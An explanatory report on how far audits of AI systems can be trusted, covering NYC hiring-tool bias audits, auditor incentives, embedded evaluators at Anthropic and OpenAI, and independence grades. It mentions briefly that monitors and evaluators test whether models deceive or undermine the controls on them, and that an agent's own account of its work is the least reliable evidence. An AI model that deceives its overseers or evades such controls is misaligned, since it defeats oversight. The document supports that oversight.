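Brundage and colleagues propose a scale that would tell readers how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer deserves. It has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

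- **AAL-1** matches the best outside assessments available in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the minimum for all developers of the most capable models.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more confidential information, so that it depends less on the company's statements and can assess the risks of the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
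- **AAL-3** continues in the same direction, with fewer assumptions taken for granted and a wider range of systems and internal processes under examination.
- **AAL-4** lets the auditor rule out the possibility that the company deceived it about anything important.

In January 2026 the two highest levels of the scale were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, so no audit a developer could buy then could rule out that the developer had misled the auditor. Few certificates mention this, and a scale that makes it explicit would be useful for that reason alone.

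The level shows how much the auditor took on trust, but not whether its tests were well designed, which even an auditor with deep access could get wrong. If auditors also assign their own levels, readers have to trust them about that too. The scale isn't meant for a loan scorer, but the bank can apply the same idea by asking which statements in the report the auditor verified and which it copied from the developer.

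### New York's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first city to make employers publish audit results. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) passed in November of that year and took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants for a job or promotion must commission a yearly independent audit, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

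The procedure is public because the city's rules set out the calculations. The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool moves forward. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of a group that scored above the median. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. This just satisfies the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines from 1978, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a procedure disadvantages a group. But with so few applicants, the ratio could easily have come out differently by chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, the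 interval would run from about 0.73 to 0.88.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating this law, though it might well violate others. Federal support for the four-fifths rule is also weakening. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the federal guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination. The National Law Review reported in mid-2026 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind parts of the 1978 guidelines, with final action projected for November. Even if the EEOC does so, New York's employers would still have to publish impact ratios under Local Law 144.

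### What the published audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, is the fullest study of these audits. The team knew of no public collection of the summaries, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for them, starting when the law took effect. They searched employers' careers pages and privacy policies, auditors' websites and search engines. Some employers had erased the old audit by posting the new year's at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies. They left out one report that disappeared before they had saved it properly. They then copied the results into a single dataset and checked every entry against the original.

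By early November 2024, the six researchers had collected 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports covered 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. They probably missed some reports. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring tools, but the team published its data and code, so readers can check the work for bias.

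They found that 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of the White group's. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

Even the seemingly simple ratio caused confusion. Under the city's definition it can never exceed 1, because each group is compared with the best-performing one. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which means the auditor had used some other group for the comparison. Using another group can make a tool look fairer. If three groups have selection rates of 50%, 45% and 40%, the third has a ratio of 0.80 when compared with the first but 0.89 when compared with the second.

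**Missing demographic data.** In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose the tool in the earlier example, which selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, also selected 4 of 40 applicants who didn't give their sex. An auditor who follows the city's rules leaves those 40 out and reports a ratio of 0.80. If all 40 were women, the tool selected 44 of 140 women, or 31%, and the ratio falls to 0.63. If they were all men, it selected 54 of 140 men, or 39%, slightly below the 40% rate for women.

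Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could move each published ratio. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). For the women in the example, the limits are 40/140 and 80/140. Dividing both by the men's 50% gives a ratio between 0.57 and 1.14. This range is wider than the earlier one because it also allows for not knowing how many of the 40 unknown applicants the tool selected.

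The lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios for which the researchers could calculate it. This test is deliberately extreme, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The result therefore depends heavily on what is assumed about the people the auditors left out.

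Auditors could narrow it with little effort by also reporting the selection rate of the unknown applicants, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. In the example, that rate is 10%, against 45% for everyone else, which should make any reader ask who the unknown applicants were.

**Opaque pooling.** The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This gives a larger sample, but it can hide what happens at each employer. Suppose one employer's tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. A bigger employer uses the same tool and selects 300 of 1,000 men and 330 of 1,000 women. In the combined data, the tool selects 360 of 1,100 men and 360 of 1,100 women, so the ratio is 1, and the first employer could publish that figure.

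Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. They found many identical results in reports from different employers, including JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. All the repeated results were in audits by DCI Consulting Group, and all but one of the reports concerned tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling data from several employers may explain the repetition and would have been legal, but the reports didn't make this clear. Auditors may also pool different kinds of jobs. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

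**Test data.** When there isn't enough real data, the law lets the auditor use "test data", which can be almost anything. Only 16% of the reports relied on it, while 75% used real applicants and 9% didn't make the source clear. But some of the test data could not have revealed bias. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so the ratios would have come out close to 1 however biased the real tool was. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate.

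**Unrepresentative metrics.** For tools that give scores, the impact ratio required by law is based on who scores above the median, but employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 are men and 6 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. The law requires the first figure. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report the differences at every possible cut-off.

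Many reports also lacked basic facts. The researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. They could not identify the job in 62%, or the auditor in 3.4%. Without a version number, they often couldn't tell whether a change in the results from 2023 to 2024 came from the tool or the applicants. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

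The auditor BABL AI went beyond the required figures and stated that tools had "passed", even in audits where the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues cite its audits of matching software from the vendor Eightfold as examples. BABL AI is one of the few firms to have published its audit framework, so a published method does not guarantee an informative verdict. Gerchick and colleagues also found no published audit by BABL AI that recorded a failure, but this is harder to interpret because clients whose tools failed may have kept the reports to themselves.

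### Audits that employers did not publish

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the labour market may differ.

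Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know whether the employers without a published audit, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, for instance by counting for more than any other factor, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one has to publish an audit. A missing report could mean that the employer has no such tool, thinks the law doesn't apply, hasn't found an auditor or has hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

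Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. This can be consistent with the finding that 53% of audits had a low ratio, because each report contains many ratios. If nine low ratios fell at random across the 13 different reports in this study, about half of the reports would have at least one. An employer can therefore truthfully advertise that nearly all its ratios were above 0.8 even though one group did badly.

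Auditors' accounts suggest that the published audits are the favorable ones. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Drawing on those interviews, Wright and colleagues report that people in the industry believed many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

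Such clients have a financial motive to withhold bad results. Breaking Local Law 144 costs at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, while a published low ratio could be used as evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. This doesn't prove that employers are hiding bad results, but a customer can reduce the risk by asking a vendor for every audit of the tool, including unpublished ones.

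The interviews also show how much discretion an auditor has even when the calculation is fixed. The city gave almost no guidance on sampling, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said they would never do so, but a reader of the summary would have no way to tell. The city's rules forbid auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but auditors reported that people still did so, often from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the population is. Other clients at first refused to believe bad results and insisted they must have sent the wrong data.

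Auditors also struggled to get data. The law puts its duties on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the records and may not want to share them. Some auditors said confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers were an obstacle. If a report doesn't describe the auditor's access, readers can't tell whether the auditor overcame these problems or worked with whatever the vendor chose to send.

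### How the city checked the reports

A regulator could make up for reports that lack detail by checking the audits itself. In New York, that job belongs to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Its commissioner at the time told the council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to acquire it (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

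In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of how the agency had enforced New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

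Timko and Schmidt give a longer account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI Consulting Group, the auditor with the repeated results. They write that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. Nobody has ruled on whether the 17 potential violations are real. Even so, two groups of officials reached very different conclusions from the same documents, which suggests that a published summary protects people only if somebody competent reads it.

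The 32 companies were also among the easiest to check. The agency took them from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published something. To find others, the agency relied mainly on complaints, but it received only two in the period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. One likely reason is that callers to the city's helpline were not put through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls, 75% never reached the agency, DLA Piper reports. In one, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

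The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

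Its position may have changed since. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More staff would help the agency read the summaries, but it would still have to ask for the sampling records and the unknown applicants' results, because the law doesn't require employers to publish them.

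## Checking who pays the auditor and who controls the report

Even if the developer gives the bank all ten facts about the loan scorer's audit, the bank still needs a reason to believe them. If the auditor had published its procedure and data, other people could repeat the work and might expose an invented result. A secret method makes exposure much less likely, so the bank has to consider what the auditor gains or loses by telling the truth. That depends on who chose the auditor, who pays it and who can change its report. In an ordinary commercial audit, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and their contract may also give the developer a say over the report's text.

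An audit firm can favour the developer without lying and without being asked for a false report. A firm that earns £140,000 a year from the developer knows that a bad result may send the developer to a competitor. The audit involves dozens of small decisions, such as whether to count the 40 applications that gave no income, and a firm that wants to keep its client can settle each of them in the client's favour.

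There is most room for such decisions where experts disagree about method. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI systems, so the argument also applies to Cotra's own employer.

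### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They and the regulator picked about half of the plants at random and changed the audit system there in four ways:

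1. The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. The auditor's money came from a central pool. The fee was flat and high enough to pay for real measurements.
3. Independent engineers did back-checks, which means that they returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned a bonus if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

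The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's emissions complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from better auditors getting the work.

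Pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings vary). Most of the drop came from the plants that polluted most, even though all plants faced the same legal limits. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its normal rules.

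The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because random assignment, central payment and back-checks all began together. The bonus came a year later, which gives a hint about its effect, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were real. Judging by the incentives, I think the back-checks contributed a good deal.

An auditor who gets a flat fee and doesn't need to please the plant has no reason to lie, but also has no reason to measure carefully. Copying only the central pool is therefore unlikely to produce an 80% improvement.

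Parts of the design would suit AI audits. For New York's hiring tools, where the city fixes the calculation, an official could keep a list of qualified auditors and draw one at random for each employer. Employers could pay into a pool according to their size. Back-checks should be easier than in Gujarat, where a chimney's emissions change from day to day, because a second auditor can run the same applications through a saved copy of the software, which the developer would have to keep.

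Random assignment is harder for the most advanced AI models because few organisations have the skills and security to examine them. The accuracy bonus also needs a trustworthy second measurement. Gujarat had legal limits and standard ways of measuring each pollutant, but two AI auditors who use the same poor test can agree and both be wrong.

### Factory audits and car inspections

Global brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for problems such as child labour, unpaid overtime and locked fire exits. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

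In the loan-scoring example, the bank corresponds to the buyer and the developer to the supplier, so the result favours audits that the bank pays for. It also gives the bank reason to ask who did the work, how much training they had and how often they have audited this developer. If the audit firm sends the same person every year, its audits may take less time but be less candid.

The study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody randomly assigned the auditors or the payers, and nobody reinspected the factories to count the true violations. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may simply run better factories.

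*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, shows how customers can pressure inspectors without saying anything. It covers 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private test centres. Centres with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Competition among AI assurance firms could have the same effect if developers can switch freely from a strict firm to a lenient one.

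### Alternatives to payment by the client

Brundage and colleagues want to make such moves harder with standard terms of engagement for all auditors. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and AI companies. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients.

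Fourteen of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems or other products: AVERI, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, UL Solutions and AIUC, which sells the AIUC-1 certificate. These organisations would gain from a rule that more companies need audits. However, the paper takes a position on payment that is inconvenient for firms that depend on clients' fees, and it proposes a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

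Any replacement for the client's fee makes the auditor dependent on somebody else:

- **The relying party pays.** The bank wants to know the truth about the loan scorer. But once one bank has bought the audit, others will want to read it for nothing, so each has a reason to wait. Several banks could share the cost.
- **All developers pay a levy.** The US body that inspects the auditors of listed companies gets most of its money this way, and a company can't withhold its share because it dislikes a finding. Whoever runs the pool then has power over the auditors.
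- **An insurer pays.** An insurer that covers the loan scorer's failures loses money if the audit is wrong. It has less reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim, such as unfair refusals that applicants don't discover.
- **Donors pay.** This works for a few nonprofits that study the most advanced models, but donors are unlikely to fund yearly audits of thousands of lending and hiring tools.

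METR is the best-known example of the last model. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It does use a lot of free access to their models. A sceptic might add that people who donate to METR tend to fear advanced AI and may prefer alarming results. One of its reviews is evidence against this. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but criticised the evidence Anthropic gave.

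### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator that takes no fee may still need the company's permission to see a model and to publish what it finds. Two sets of agreements from late 2026 show how much these permissions can vary.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

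Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is also a business partner that helps large companies adopt Anthropic's models. Its income from this work is probably small for a company of its size, but readers of its findings should know about it.

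Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

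Even a justified redaction can leave the public with a conclusion and little of the evidence for it. METR's contract reduced this problem by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The assessment also informed the public about Anthropic's own reporting. Anthropic had reported in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An evaluator whose client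 could veto its report might not have been able to point this out.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that outside evaluators would get employee-like access there too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published principles for assessors that month, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A short delay makes sense if a report describes a security hole, but a delay with no final date could in effect block publication.

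The table compares the terms, using statements by the companies and evaluators, some of which are quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Evaluator and company | Work | Limit on the evaluator | Protection for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can say whether its findings rest on redacted evidence |
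| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them; six people for four months | Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour by a model in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | The first phase covers only that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
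| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour; six weeks | OpenAI approves the staff, and Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses | Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

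Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. That right matters most where the evaluator relies on conversations. Employees can tell an evaluator which problems it has missed, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, which may deter someone who wants to report a problem quietly.

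In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

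Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the two organizations also intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details, so Transluce could lose that work if its report is harsh. There is no sign that this will influence its findings, and its promise to publish any requests OpenAI refuses would make retaliation easier to notice.

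Goodfire's agreement is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but people who rely on audits shouldn't count it as an independent opinion on those models.

### What AEF-1 adds

Transluce's final report will use AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, access and transparency, to document the conditions it worked under.

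The main benefit for a buyer is that evaluators who follow one standard have to answer the same questions. Those questions are about an evaluator's relationship with its client, so the bank could ask an assurance firm for a statement against AEF-1 even if the firm keeps its test materials secret. Disclosing a restriction doesn't remove it, though. Readers of Transluce's report will know that it leaves out OpenAI's internal-only models, but not how those models behaved.

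### Contract terms to ask for

The bank can't assign auditors at random or set up a levy, but it can ask the developer for the parts of the audit contract that cover independence. The developer can black out the prices. The table gives five terms with possible wording for the loan-scoring audit. The time periods are judgement calls, and other buyers may want different ones.

| Term | Possible wording | How somebody could get round it |
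|---|---|---|
| Fee not tied to the result | The developer pays the same amount on the same dates whether the system passes or fails | The developer hints at more work after a pass |
| Limit on income from one client | The firm gets no more than 15% of its yearly revenue from the developer and related companies | The developer's investors pay for other projects |
| No consulting on the audited controls | In the past two years, the firm has not designed, sold or advised on anything it examines | A sister company does the consulting |
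| Right to publish or resign publicly | The firm may publish its conclusion 30 days after the developer receives it, and may resign and say why | The developer calls the reasons confidential |
| Disclosure of earlier drafts | The firm keeps every draft that the developer saw and gives the bank a list of changes to the findings | The developer makes its objections by phone before the first draft |

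The 15% figure comes from the international ethics code for accountants. If an accounting firm gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed audit client for two years in a row, the code requires disclosure and an outside review of the work. If this continues for five years, the firm normally has to give up the audit. A small AI assurance firm may find it hard to stay below 15%, because with revenue of £2 million, one £300,000 client would put it at the limit. A new firm could instead disclose the percentage and say when it expects to get below 15%.

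The rule against consulting has a precedent in financial auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and in 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit.

Research on whether such services corrupt audits is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), by Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson, found that companies that bought more of these services showed more signs of manipulated profits. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), by Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam, found no link between the services and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. The narrower rule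 in the table has a simpler basis, which is that a firm that designed the developer's fairness controls would have to criticise its own work to fail them.

Public resignation also has a precedent in financial auditing. When a listed US company changes its auditor, it must disclose whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor left, and describe any serious disagreements. The auditor must then state publicly whether it agrees with that account. AI assurance firms have no such duty, so an auditor that leaves over a bad result may be contractually required to stay silent, and the developer can hire another without disclosing the change.

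METR has shown that disclosing drafts is practical. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, with a list of the differences. In the original, METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". If METR had published only the updated version, readers might not have learned how much changed after its review.

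### Grading independence by its weakest part

An auditor can satisfy all five terms and still depend on the client for its evidence. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a grade that accounts for this dependence. They designed it for audits of AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, and for audits in which another AI does some of the checking. The grade has three parts, each scored from 0 to 3.

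On control of the auditor, a developer that reviews itself scores 0, and a second team inside the same company scores 1. A separate organisation that the developer pays scores 2. A score of 3 requires somebody other than the developer to appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor to have enforceable rights of access.

An audit scores 0 for shared technology if the auditor checks an agent with an AI built on the same model, because both may overlook the same faults. The score rises as the two systems have less in common. A check by a person, or by software that doesn't use machine learning, can score 3.

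The agent's own account of what it did scores 0 for reliability as evidence. Logs that the developer controls score 1, because the agent can't alter them but the developer can. Records score 2 if an outside witness would expose any later change. They score 3 if they come from a protected system such as a secure enclave, which also makes them hard to fabricate.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. Suppose the bank buys an agent that approves small loans by itself. The developer pays an assurance firm (a score of 2), which examines the agent with an AI built on the same model (0) and relies on the developer's logs (1), so the grade is 0. If the firm switches to an unrelated model, its technology score rises to 2 and the grade rises to 1. If the bank then appoints and pays the firm itself and secures rights of access, the grade stays at 1, because the developer could still have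 altered the logs. The bank would do better to spend its money first on evidence the developer cannot alter.

The mathematics behind the technology score is simple. Let the agent's built-in checks and the auditor's AI each miss a fault with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 20% and the misses are unrelated, both miss 4% of faults. If *ρ* is 0.5, both miss 12%, and if *ρ* is 1, both miss 20%, so the auditor adds nothing. Hiring more auditors with the same technology helps little, because *n* auditors are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and hiring more never raises that above two.

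Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on values they chose. For example, they assumed that 90% of misses by an auditor from the same model family have a shared cause. The figure illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure any real audit.

Taking the lowest score prevents a firm from advertising its financial independence from the developer while relying on the developer's logs. It also discards information, since scores of 2, 3 and 3 give the same grade as 2, 2 and 2, so a buyer should ask for all three scores. The categories can also be too coarse. METR takes no money from OpenAI or Anthropic, which is better than the usual arrangement, but it works with them by agreement and has no legal right of access, so it falls between 2 and 3 for control.

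Like an AI Assurance Level, the grade doesn't show whether the tests were any good. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces "only well-attested irrelevance". They add that an authentic record may be incomplete, and want each important record to include a description of what it covers and leaves out. They would consider an ordinary audit enough for the conventional loan scorer, which advises a human lender. The bank can still use the scores for control and evidence.

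## Checking what an accreditation or certificate covers

A bank that can't read the auditor's method could rely on somebody who has. In other industries, accreditors send experts into laboratories to examine confidential procedures and judge whether they work. Most AI certificates and accreditations cover something else, usually how a company organises its work, so the bank has to check what each one covers.

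### From the developer's certificate to the accreditor's peers

Suppose the developer of the loan scorer shows the bank a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to run part of its business. The certifier that issued the certificate examined the developer, an accreditor examined the certifier, and foreign accreditors examined the accreditor.

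The certifier comes closest to examining the loan scorer. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, put someone in charge, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The standard also lists 38 controls, and the developer must justify leaving any of them out. The certifier's auditors read the documents, interview staff and look at a sample of records. They return every year for a shorter check, and the certificate expires after three years.

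None of this requires anyone to score a loan application. The developer also sets its own limits on acceptable risk. If it carefully decides and documents that an applicant's sex may move the score by 20 points, its management system could pass while the scorer fails the bank's one-point limit. Brown (2026) makes the same point in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* about an organisation with excellent AI paperwork and a biased hiring model.

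For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. Many of them criticised ISO/IEC 42001 because an auditor may check only whether a process exists, not how good it is. One said a company could meet some of the requirements "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount".

A certified process can still produce a bad product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for about a decade, even though the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality management system and visited regularly. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, and PIP hid the silicone and the records of buying it. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no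 general duty to examine the implants themselves.

The accreditor checks the certifier against two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to anyone who certifies management systems. It requires auditors to be competent and impartial, requires someone who did not take part in the audit to decide whether to grant the certificate, and forbids certifiers from consulting on management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for AI, such as what an audit team must know about the technology and how to determine the length of the audit.

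In Britain the accreditor is UKAS. In the United States it is often the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). According to the audit firm Sensiba, ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. Accreditors read a certifier's files and watch its auditors at work. UKAS was carrying out these checks in Britain, the United States, China and India in 2025, when seven certifiers were close to accreditation and another 12 had applied. One of the seven, BSI, now lists accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 from UKAS, ANAB and the Dutch body RvA.

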